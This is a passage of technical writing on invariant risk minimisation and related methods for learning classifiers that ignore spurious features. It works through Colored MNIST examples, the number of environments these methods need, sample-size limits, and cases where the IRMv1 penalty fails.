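The second term penalizes curvature only when $\ell'f_{jj}$ is positive. When it is negative, curvature lowers the objective. The term does penalize the cubic. At $c=s=1$ with a positive label, the cubic's slope is zero but its second derivative is $-24$, and the term is about $0.57\,\alpha^2v_s^2$, where $v_s$ is the correlation for the spurious coordinate. Noise in either direction lowers the score there, which raises the loss. A function that is constant near each training point, such as the pair of rectified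 units, has no slope or curvature there, so neither term penalizes it.

The equivalence requires small noise. In the Colored MNIST test of how much separate coordinates matter, Pal and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ in a latent space whose coordinates have a spread of about 1. Noise this large can move an example most of the way from one colour to the other. The consistency term then compares outputs at quite different values of the spurious feature, much as the perturbation training of Heo and colleagues does. The expansion around a single point no longer describes this term. The larger noise may well be why the method works there, but if so, the theorem does not explain the result.

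The expansion also assumes that the classifier has three continuous derivatives. Rectified units have kinks, and their second derivative is zero between them. For these units the formula therefore reduces to the gradient penalty and omits the effect of noise that crosses a kink. The encoder also trains together with the classifier, so it could reduce the effect of the noise by stretching the colour coordinate, which leaves the correlation $v_j$ unchanged. The autoencoder's objective counteracts this by pulling the coordinates back towards unit spread.

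Most of all, the method depends on choosing the right directions. The weights $v_j$ pick out coordinates that correlate with the label, whether the correlation is spurious or genuine. On Colored MNIST they correctly pick out colour, the spurious feature. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in Pal and colleagues' training data, a correlation of 0.8, and the coordinate that tracked colour reached 0.72. A single coordinate that captured shape completely would reach only 0.5, and in practice shape spreads over several coordinates with lower values. When Pal and colleagues weakened the pressure towards separate coordinates, the correlation with colour spread over many of them and the method did no better than standard training. The cows and camels would be harder, because if one coordinate tracked the animal's shape, which determines the label, it would have the highest correlation and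 receive the most noise.

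## When invariant risk minimisation provably finds the invariant predictor

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) identifies spurious features by comparing environments. In Colored MNIST, it can identify colour as spurious only because colour's link to the label differs between the two training environments, while shape's does not.

### The two-level objective

Let $w$ be the last step of the classifier, which acts on the representation $\Phi$, and let $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ be the average loss in environment $e$. Arjovsky and colleagues define IRM as

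$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

The constraint, environment invariance, requires that retraining the last step, $w$, on any single environment would not lower the loss there. If $w$ can be any function, and the loss is the squared error or the logistic loss, this means that the average label given $\Phi(x)$ is the same in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation also minimises the sum of losses because useless representations can satisfy the constraint. For example, a representation that discards the whole input satisfies it whenever the class proportions are the same in every environment.

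Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression. A core variable $x_c$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The target is $y=x_c$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the spurious variable is $x_s=y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. The best linear prediction from both variables is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_c+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_s ,$$

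which puts a weight of 0.91 on $x_s$ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from $x_c$ alone has weight 1 in both. ERM on the pooled data gives $x_s$ a weight of 0.94. Minimising the loss of the worst environment doesn't help either, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the result is also a solution for some weighted mix of the environments, and here every mix gives $x_s$ a weight above 0.9.

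### From the constraint to a squared gradient

Solving the problem as stated takes a lot of compute, because checking the constraint for a single $\Phi$ requires a separate training run in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty on how far $w$ is from optimal.

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best last step. To see why it fails, take the representation $(x_c,\,c\,x_s)$, where $c$ controls how much of the spurious variable gets through, and fix $w=(1,0)$. The environment's best last step is

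$$\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1},\ \frac{\sigma^2}{c\,(\sigma^2+1)}\Big).$$

At $c=0$ the spurious variable is removed and the distance is zero. At $c=0.01$ the second coefficient is about 91 for $\sigma^2=10$, because the last step has to undo the shrinking by $c$. The penalty is therefore very large near the correct answer, $c=0$, and falls as $c$ grows, which pushes gradient descent away from it.

In least squares, the best last step $w$ satisfies $\mathbb E[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w=\mathbb E[\Phi y]$. Arjovsky and colleagues use a better penalty, the squared difference between the two sides of this equation, which involves no division by $c$. In the example the difference is $(0,-c\sigma^2)$, so the penalty is $c^2\sigma^4$, a smooth convex function of $c$ with its minimum at $c=0$.

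The difference between the two sides is also half the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$, which suggests how to treat other losses. When the loss is convex in $w$, its gradient is zero exactly where $w$ is optimal, and the squared gradient measures how far $w$ is from optimal in the following sense. Near the optimum, the gradient is roughly the curvature times the distance to the optimum, and retraining $w$ on the environment would reduce the loss by roughly the squared gradient divided by twice the curvature.

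One loophole remains. Multiplying $\Phi$ by 0.1 and $w$ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the gradient by 10 and the penalty by 100. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$. This costs nothing in principle, since the representation can absorb any invertible change to the last step. They could even fix $w=(1,0,\dots,0)$, in which case only the first coordinate of $\Phi$ matters, so they let $\Phi$ output a single score and set $w$ to the number 1. The result is IRMv1:

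$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire classifier, and $w$ is a fixed dummy multiplier. The penalty measures how sensitive an environment's risk is to scaling all the scores slightly up or down.

For linear predictors with a convex loss, reducing the last layer to one number loses nothing. Let $v$ be the predictor's weights on the input. By the chain rule, the derivative in the penalty is $v\cdot\nabla R^e(v)$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $v$ satisfies the IRM constraint for some linear representation if and only if this derivative is zero in every environment. If $v=\Phi^\top w$ and $w$ is optimal in every environment, then $\Phi\nabla R^e(v)=0$, and taking the inner product with $w$ gives $v\cdot\nabla R^e(v)=0$. For the converse, they build a representation that discards the direction of every environment's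 gradient but keeps $v$.

In the regression example one can solve these conditions by hand. For weights $v_c$ and $v_s$, the derivative is zero in an environment when

$$v_c^2+2v_cv_s+2v_s^2-v_c-2v_s+\frac{v_s^2}{\sigma^2}=0 .$$

This is an ellipse, and with a single environment every point on it is a possible solution. With two environments, subtracting one equation from the other gives $v_s^2\,(\tfrac1{10}-\tfrac1{20})=0$, so $v_s=0$ and $v_c$ is 0 or 1. The predictor with $v_c=1$ has half the squared error of the zero predictor, so the loss term selects it, and IRM finds the invariant predictor exactly.

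The argument requires the loss to be convex in the last step. Arjovsky points out in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), that if this step is non-linear, the loss is generally not convex in it, and a zero gradient may indicate only a saddle point. He calls designing penalties for that case an open problem.

Squaring a gradient estimated from a small batch overstates the penalty, because noise adds to the square. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two independent batches, which gives the right value on average.

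### The penalty on Colored MNIST

Take a rule that looks at one feature and gives a score of size $h$ in favour of the label that the feature suggests. If the feature agrees with the label with probability $p_e$ in environment $e$, the logistic loss with multiplier $w$ is

$$R^e(w)=p_e\log(1+e^{-wh})+(1-p_e)\log(1+e^{wh}),$$

and its derivative at $w=1$ is $h\,(q-p_e)$, where $q=1/(1+e^{-h})$ is the confidence that the score expresses. The derivative is zero when confidence matches accuracy, at $h=\log\frac{p_e}{1-p_e}$. For colour, this best logit is 2.20 in the environment with 90% agreement and 1.39 in the one with 80%. For shape it is 1.10 in both.

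The colour rule that best fits the pooled data has a logit of 1.73, which corresponds to 85% confidence. Its derivative is $1.73\times(0.85-0.90)\approx-0.087$ in the first environment, where the rule is underconfident, and $+0.087$ in the second, where it is overconfident. The shape rule has a derivative of zero in both.

| Rule | Loss, summed over environments | Squared gradient, summed |
|---|---|---|
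| Colour, logit 1.73 | 0.845 | 0.015 |
| Shape, logit 1.10 | 1.125 | 0 |
| Score always zero | 1.386 | 0 |

The colour rule's loss is about 0.28 lower than the shape rule's, so the shape rule has the lower penalised loss only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds $0.28/0.015\approx19$. Letting the colour rule adjust its logit to the penalty raises this threshold only slightly, to about 19.5. The weight has to be large because the colour rule is nearly optimal in each environment. Retraining the last step would lower its loss by 0.011 in the first environment and 0.009 in the second, far less than colour contributes to prediction.

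The ERM solution, however, is the sum of the colour and shape logits rather than a pure colour rule. Its summed loss is 0.709, and its gradients are only about $\mp0.058$ because shape contributes to every score. The shape rule has a lower penalised loss than this predictor once the penalty weight exceeds about 62.

With a large enough weight, IRMv1 favours shape here. For any classifier that uses these two features and treats the two classes alike, the derivative is a linear function of the agreement rate $p_e$. If it is zero at both 90% and 80%, it is zero at every rate, including the 10% at test. Only the shape rule and the zero score satisfy these two conditions, and the shape rule has the lower loss. At any finite weight, though, the minimiser uses some colour. The penalty is the square of a quantity that is zero at the shape rule, so it is flat there, while adding a little colour immediately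 reduces the loss. The solution approaches the shape rule only as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

### How many environments a linear model needs

The original guarantee covers linear models whose input $x$ is a linear mixture of core features $z_c$ and spurious features $z_s$. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that some linear map can recover $z_c$ from $x$. They also assume that the target is $y=\gamma\cdot z_c+\epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $z_c$. The spurious features may depend on both $z_c$ and $\epsilon$ in any way.

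Let $d$ be the dimension of $x$ and $r$ the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. The theorem requires more than

$$d-r+\frac dr$$

training environments, and they must lie in what the paper calls linear general position. This means that for every non-zero vector $u$, the vectors $\mathbb E_e[xx^\top]u-\mathbb E_e[x\epsilon]$, one per environment, span more than $d-r$ dimensions. If both conditions hold, any last step that is optimal on $\Phi$ in all the training environments is optimal in every other environment that fits the model.

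The proof is a counting argument. Let $u$ be the difference between the learned weights and the true ones. Optimality in an environment means that $\Phi$ sends that environment's vector to zero. Since $\Phi$ has rank $r$, it can send at most $d-r$ linearly independent vectors to zero. If $u$ were nonzero, general position would make the environments' vectors span more than $d-r$ dimensions, so $u$ must be zero. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, given enough environments, general position fails only for a set of second-moment matrices of measure zero.

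The required number of environments is large. With 100 inputs, the formula requires more than 52 for a representation of rank 50 and more than 199 for one of rank 1. Fewer are sometimes enough. The regression above has $d=2$ and $r=1$, so the formula requires more than three environments, but it needed only two.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for a simple classification model. The label $y$ is $\pm1$. The core features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment. The $d_s$ spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ change with the environment. The classifier's input is an invertible linear mixture of all these features. The model assumes unlimited data, so any failure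 is due to the objective rather than to sampling error.

Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_s$ the number of spurious dimensions. If $E>d_s$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier on top ignores the spurious features. If $E\le d_s$ and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only core features. Under these conditions, the global minimum of IRM is the invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

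A small example explains the threshold. Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1, and their means for positive cases are $(2,1)$ in one hospital and $(1,2)$ in another. Each feature alone has a different link to the label in the two hospitals. Their sum, however, has mean 3 and variance 2 in both, so the best coefficient on it is 3 in both, and the IRM constraint cannot distinguish it from a core feature. Adding a third hospital with means $(3,3)$ rules out the sum, because the best coefficient there is 6, and no other non-zero combination of the two features satisfies the constraint in all three hospitals. In general, a combination has $d_s$ adjustable weights and each environment imposes one equation on them, so a non-zero solution normally exists until there are $d_s+1$ environments.

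Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and still outperform the invariant predictor in the training environments. In the hospital example with balanced classes, a core signal with $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c=1$ gives the invariant predictor an error rate of 16%, while the sum of the spurious features has an error rate of 1.7%. In a new hospital where the means are $(-2,-1)$, the sum's error rate rises to 98.3%.

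The two conditions differ most when the input is high-dimensional. With five core and 100 spurious features in a 105-dimensional input, the formula of Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than 121 environments at the ideal rank of 5, while the condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 101. If the same features appear in an image of 10,000 pixels, the first requirement rises to nearly 12,000 and the second stays at 101. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the original theorem depends on the rank of $\Phi$, which the IRM objective does not control. But 101 environments, such as hospitals, is still more than most datasets are likely to have, and Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that even that many may not be enough with non-linear representations.

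For Colored MNIST, a theorem in Arjovsky's thesis applies to any representation, linear or not, with only two environments. It assumes that a discrete core feature determines the label up to random flips, and that a binary spurious feature is a copy of the label, flipped at a rate that depends on the environment. For almost every pair of flip rates, any representation $\Phi$ for which the average label given $\Phi(x)$ is the same in both environments must discard the spurious feature. Among these, the one with the lowest loss keeps the core feature intact.

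The conditional probabilities make this plausible. Suppose the representation keeps both features, and the digit's shape suggests label 1. When colour agrees with shape, the probability of label 1 is 96% in the first training environment and 92% in the second. When colour disagrees, it is 25% and 43%. The theorem's condition compares the environments separately at each combination of shape and colour. IRMv1 checks only one average per environment, taken over all the combinations, so errors can cancel. The theorem therefore supports the IRM objective on Colored MNIST more directly than it supports IRMv1, which can accept a non-invariant classifier at other flip rates.

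The thesis also has a theorem for general non-linear models. It requires more than $q/m$ environments for a model with $q$ parameters and $m$ features, so a model with a million parameters and 100 features would need more than 10,000. The theorem also relies on a general-position assumption. Arjovsky showed that the linear version of this assumption typically holds, but he could not show the same for the non-linear version, and he describes the result as mostly illustrative.

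### Learning invariance without environment labels

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from. Several methods try to reconstruct the environments from the inputs and labels alone. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that this is impossible without further assumptions.

Lin and colleagues' counterexample has the same structure as Colored MNIST. In the pooled data, one binary feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another agrees 85% of the time, independently given the label. The data could have come from two equally large environments like those of Colored MNIST, where the first feature is stable and the second agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They could also have come from two equally large environments where the second feature is stable and the first agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both pairs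 of environments produce the same pooled distribution but have opposite core features, so an algorithm given only the pooled data must get the core feature wrong for at least one pair. Lin and colleagues prove that every such pooled distribution could also have come from alternative environments of this kind.

They also built the second history as a dataset, with colour as the core feature, and ran four methods on both versions. LfF (learning from failure) gives more weight to examples that a simple network gets wrong. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers environments from the behaviour of a standard classifier, on the assumption that the classifier relies on the shortcut.

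| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matches IRM on the first dataset because EIIL's assumption is true there. On the second, the standard classifier relies mostly on the core feature, and EIIL discards that feature.

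ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns examples to $K$ groups, and training solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\big[R_k(w\circ\Phi)-R_k(w_k\circ\Phi)\big],$$

where $R_k$ is the loss in group $k$, weighted by the group's share of the data. Each bracket is the loss that a group could save with its own last step $w_k$. For the colour rule on Colored MNIST with the true environments, these are the savings of 0.011 and 0.009 from before, apart from the weighting. IRMv1 approximates such savings with a squared gradient, whereas ZIN measures them by training the extra last steps. The maximisation over $\rho$ looks for the grouping in which the current representation is least stable.

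Lin and colleagues give two conditions on $Z$ for this to work. The first is that once the core features are known, no grouping based on $Z$ helps to predict the label. The second is that for every spurious feature, there is a grouping based on $Z$ in which the feature's link to the label differs between groups. If the first fails, ZIN drops core features, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. They prove that the conditions are sufficient, and under slightly different assumptions also necessary, when the features are separate inputs and $\Phi$ only chooses which of them to keep. Such a $\Phi$ cannot form the sum from the hospital example, so the main reason for needing many environments does not apply. Lin and colleagues extend the result to linear representations but have no guarantee for general non-linear ones.

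The first condition rules out groups built from the labels. If Colored MNIST were split by whether shape agrees with the label, shape would be right 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other, so it would look like the least stable feature. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues reject any method, including EIIL, that can freely assign each training example to an environment.

In their experiments, ZIN came close to IRM with the true environments when $Z$ suited the task. In one simulation, a core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and a spurious feature agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. With time as $Z$, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.4%, against 85.5% for IRM with the true halves and 57.3% for ERM. When trained on satellite data from outside Africa and tested on data from Africa, ZIN classified land cover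 with 66.1% accuracy using location as $Z$ and 62.5% using climate, against 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to the first condition, since climate helps to predict what grows in a place.

### Diversity, sample size and computing time

In the same simulation, raising the spurious feature's agreement in the second half from 70% to 90% reduced IRM's worst accuracy from 85.5% to 76.5%, even though IRM still had the true environments. Two environments carry less information when they are similar, and *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this reduction.

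Their model has $d$ input dimensions, and an unknown $k$-dimensional subspace contains the core features. The spurious part of the input is $\mu_e y$ plus Gaussian noise, so the vector $\mu_e$ determines how strongly each spurious coordinate follows the label in environment $e$. They summarise the diversity of the environments by a separation $\gamma$, based on the largest difference between environments in the mean of any one spurious coordinate, given the core features. If all the $\mu_e$ are equal, the environments have identical distributions, and no amount of data can identify the core subspace.

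Otherwise, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

where $k(d-k)$ is the number of parameters needed to specify the subspace. With fewer than half the critical number, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice the number, some method has an error that shrinks as the data grow. The separation enters squared and the number of environments does not. Ten environments with a separation of 0.1 therefore need 20 times as many examples each as two environments with a separation of 1.

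The gradients on Colored MNIST suggest where the square comes from. The colour rule's gradient is proportional to the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, which is 5 percentage points here. An environment needs about 200 examples for this gradient to be two standard errors from zero. If colour agreed with the label 86% and 84% of the time instead of 90% and 80%, the gap would be one point and an environment would need about 5,000 examples. The penalty weight at which shape beats colour would rise by the same factor of 25, from 19 to about 460.

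Even diverse environments must be numerous enough. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, by an amount comparable to $\gamma$. Differences among $E$ environments span at most $E-1$ directions, so this takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, which is also the condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The comparison of two environments with ten is therefore valid for a single spurious dimension, but with 100 spurious dimensions, neither set would meet the assumption. The theorem also assumes a well-behaved likelihood near the true subspace, and its proof uses, without deriving it, the claim that the information in the data grows with $\gamma^2$.

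Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of diversity on simulated data with four environments and 20 features, four of them core. Raising the separation from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20%, the level expected from random picks, to 100%. The full condition requires 17 environments, far more than four, but each feature in this test was already either core or spurious, so the methods only had to select features rather than find an unknown mixture.

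Their experiment on Colored MNIST is harder to interpret. When they raised the difference between the training environments' flip rates from 0 to 0.8, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84%. But the accuracy of ERM, which ignores the environments, rose from 54% to 76%, so most of IRM's gain cannot come from the invariance penalty. IRM was also ahead of ERM when the flip rates were equal, where the environments contain no usable information according to the theory.

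Even with enough data, finding the core subspace can take too long in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct a family of problems in which a single hidden direction $v$, involving only a few of many input coordinates, carries all the core information about the label. They add one spurious coordinate, equal to $\mu_e y$ plus noise. An exhaustive search through candidate directions finds $v$ with a number of examples polynomial in the problem size, but takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to $v$ would also solve the sparse recovery problem from which they built the family. The construction needs only two environments.

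The result assumes, without proof, that this sparse recovery problem is hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse predictive direction from the samples with constant success probability. The planted clique problem, a widely used benchmark of hardness, motivates the assumption. The task in that problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Zhou and colleagues say that they do not derive the assumption from planted clique. They also show that a simple version of the recovery problem is easy. If the inputs and label are jointly Gaussian and their covariance points along $v$, averaging input times label over the examples reveals the direction. The assumption must therefore concern problems where this averaging does not work.

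Even if the assumption is true, the difficulty in this construction has little to do with spurious features. The spurious coordinate is a separate input, and its changing covariance with the label identifies it. The hard part is finding the predictive direction among the other inputs, which would be just as hard in a single environment with no spurious feature. In simulations with many near-invariant decoys, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best polynomial-time method with up to 27 times fewer examples. However, Zhou and colleagues did not build those simulations from the hard family, so the gap illustrates a trade-off between computing time and data but does not test the theorem.

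## How a classifier can satisfy the IRM penalty and still use the spurious feature

On Colored MNIST, checking a single average in each environment is enough for IRMv1 to find the shape rule if the penalty weight is large. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the same check can fail on a problem with two binary inputs, even with unlimited data and any number of environments.

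### A problem with two bits

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature $x_1$ is a copy of the label, flipped 10% of the time in every environment. The spurious feature $x_2$ is another copy, flipped 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. This setup is Colored MNIST with the image reduced to one bit for shape and one for colour, except that here shape predicts the label more reliably than colour does.

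Kamath and colleagues use the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Take a predictor $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let $a=0.8$ be the average of $x_1y$ and $b$ the average of $x_2y$, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is the average of $f(f-y)$, and it is zero when

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b\,w_2 .$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. If $w_2=0$, then $w_1$ is either 0 or 0.8, which gives the zero predictor and the shape rule. But $w_2$ can also be nonzero if $w_1=1/(2a)=0.625$, and then

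$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac1{4a^2}}\approx\pm0.33 .$$

Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, a co-author of the original IRM paper. The solution with $w_2=+0.33$ has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 selects it when the penalty weight is very large.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, colour flipped 20% | Loss, colour flipped 25% | Loss, colour flipped 90% |
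|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Shape rule (full IRM) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty weight | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(For ERM with colour flipped 90% of the time, Kamath and colleagues print 0.28, but their predictor gives 0.30.)

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and its loss in the new environment is higher. As the penalty's weight grows, reliance on colour increases steadily from the ERM value.

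Adding environments with other colour flip rates does not help, because a derivative that is zero at two of these rates is zero at all of them. The same property guaranteed the shape rule on the original Colored MNIST, but here it keeps the penalty at zero for the colour-using solution in every such environment. That solution also has a lower loss than the shape rule as long as the training flip rates average less than about 29%.

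The extra solutions exist only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, which for a useful core feature means a flip rate below about 14.6%. The rate in the original Colored MNIST is 25%, so there are no extra solutions that IRMv1 could reach instead of the shape rule. Oddly, a more reliable core feature can make the method fail, so success on the standard test is little evidence that it will work on problems that look easier.

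Accuracy does not reveal the failure because the classifier puts more weight on shape than on colour. The predicted class therefore always follows shape and is right 90% of the time in every environment. But changing the colour moves the score from 0.96 to 0.29, so the classifier is not functionally invariant. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these flip rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer in a network with separate branches for shape and colour, a setup closer to the two-bit problem.

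### One average instead of many

The full IRM constraint allows the retrained last step to be any function of the representation. IRMv1 allows only a linear function, which for a classifier with a single score means multiplying every score by the same number. The solution that uses colour satisfies this weaker constraint because its errors cancel.

When shape and colour both indicate the positive class, the classifier's score is 0.96, while the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other. When only shape indicates the positive class, the score is 0.29 and the average labels are 0.38 and 0.50. An unrestricted last step would lower the high score and raise the low one, by different amounts in each environment, so the classifier violates the full constraint. Rescaling cannot lower one score while raising the other. In the first environment, the high scores contribute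 $+0.007$ to the average of $f(f-y)$ and the low scores contribute $-0.007$, so the two contributions cancel.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the form of the condition. For the logistic loss, with labels 0 and 1 and $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ as the predicted probability, the IRMv1 condition is

$$\mathbb E_e\big[f(x)\,(\sigma(f(x))-y)\big]=0 .$$

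The IRMv1 condition requires only that the average of logit times error be zero in each environment. This makes the average of $fy$ equal the average of $f\sigma(f)$, but both averages can change from one environment to the next. The full constraint requires $\mathbb E_e[y\mid f(x)]=\sigma(f(x))$ at every value of the logit. Since $\sigma$ is the same in every environment, the relationship between output and label must be too.

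Kamath and colleagues give a case with this loss in which the flip rates are 5% for shape and 10% and 20% for colour. The solution that IRMv1 prefers has a logit of 4.98 when the features agree and 0.90 when they conflict, which correspond to confidences of 99.3% and 71.2%. In the first environment, the class suggested by shape is right 99.4% and 67.9% of the time, so the classifier's confidence is about 0.1 percentage points too low when the features agree and 3 points too high when they conflict. These errors cancel in the penalty's gradient because the examples where the features agree are more common and have larger logits. With colour flipped 90% of the time, this solution has a loss of 0.52, compared with 0.44 for ERM and 0.20 for the shape rule.

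The full, two-level version of IRM would remove this failure. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, it attains the lowest possible worst-environment loss. Some conditions are necessary, because Kamath and colleagues also found a case where full IRM selects the wrong invariant predictor. In their example, two features each take the value $-1$, 0 or $+1$, and the average label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature in every environment. The first feature is nonzero two-thirds of the time in every environment. The second is nonzero almost always in some environments and almost never in others. If the second feature is almost always nonzero in the training environments, IRM selects it because it has the lower loss there. The classifier is then hardly better than always predicting zero in an environment where that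 feature is nearly always zero.

### Conditioning on the label

Huh and Baidya's alternative, MRI, reverses the roles of score and label: it requires the average score given the label, $\mathbb E_e[f(x)\mid y]$, to be the same in every environment. With labels $\pm1$, the practical form MRI-v1 requires only that $\mathbb E_e[f(x)\,y]$ be equal across environments.

In the two-bit problem this average is $0.8w_1+b\,w_2$, which is the same in both environments only if $w_2=0$. Minimizing the loss then gives $w_1=0.8$, the shape rule. For a linear predictor the constraint is linear in the weights, so the problem is convex and has no spurious solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues had cautioned that their penalty is non-convex in general. In a small regression problem, most of Huh and Baidya's training runs with this penalty failed to reach the invariant solution, while MRI-v1 reached it from every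 starting point.

MRI-v1 thus removes the cancellation failure for linear predictors, but it still needs many environments. Huh and Baidya prove that it eliminates every spurious dimension if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ in general position. With fewer environments, MRI-v1 can still allow a combination of spurious features. The sum of the two hospital features in the earlier example has the same average, 3, in both hospitals, so MRI-v1 allows it, as IRM does.

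The method also requires the class proportions and the distribution of the core features to be the same in every environment. Suppose an invariant classifier gives sick patients an average score of 2 and healthy ones $-1$. The average of $fy$ is then 1.5 in a hospital where half the patients are sick and 1.2 in one where a fifth are, so the penalty would penalize the classifier even though it is invariant. For non-linear networks, Huh and Baidya offer experiments but no proof. Both methods also require the environments to overlap, and neither improved significantly on ERM on two natural-photograph datasets with little overlap.

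Their version of Colored MNIST with a 10% shape flip rate shows why loss matters as well as accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 100% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time at test. With an ordinary penalty, IRMv1 collapsed to the zero predictor. With an augmented Lagrangian, an optimisation method that can enforce a constraint without an enormous penalty weight, IRMv1 and MRI-v1 had similar test accuracy, at 91% and 90%. But test loss was 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.29 for MRI-v1, compared with 0.24 for a reference network trained on data where colour carried no information.

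### Too little data for a large penalty weight

Everything so far assumes exact averages. In a finite training sample, the flip rates differ slightly from the true ones, so a condition that holds exactly in theory can have no useful solution.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape is flipped 25% of the time and colour 10%, 20% and 30%. IRMv1 finds the shape rule. They then change the shape rates by at most half a percentage point, to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. The best weight on shape is now 0.510, 0.490 and 0.498, so no single nonzero weight is optimal in all three environments, and only the zero predictor satisfies the exact linear condition. The shape rule with weight 0.5 has a summed squared gradient of about 0.00005 and a summed loss 0.37 below the zero predictor's, so the zero predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only once the penalty weight exceeds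 about 7,300. In their Colored MNIST experiments, which follow the original setup, the penalty weights range from 100 to a million.

A smaller penalty weight can leave the classifier more reliant on the spurious feature. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) studies networks in which the weight on a feature is a product of two parameters. A penalty that is quadratic in these parameters can eliminate a spurious feature at a finite strength. A penalty that starts at fourth order only divides the feature's weight by a factor that grows with the penalty strength, so some reliance always remains. The paper finds that the IRMv1 penalty has no quadratic term. The designer therefore needs a penalty weight large enough to suppress the feature but moderate enough to tolerate sampling noise, and with little data such a value may not exist.

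*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) analyses a version of IRM in which the condition only has to hold within a tolerance, and bounds the number of examples needed to come close to the solution found with unlimited data. This addresses the sampling problem, but the solution that uses colour in the two-bit problem also meets the relaxed condition. Kamath and colleagues suggest applying a tolerance to the full constraint instead, but leave open how to implement it.

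### Networks that fit every training example

Large networks often classify all their training data correctly and with high confidence, and the IRMv1 penalty then almost disappears. Let $m=yf(x)$ be an example's margin. With the scores multiplied by $w$, its logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-wm})$, and the derivative at $w=1$ is

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}} .$$

For $m=10$ this is about $-0.0005$. If every example in an environment has this margin, the squared gradient is about $2\times10^{-7}$. The formula depends only on the margin, so the penalty is the same whether the network obtained that margin from shape, from colour or by memorising the image.

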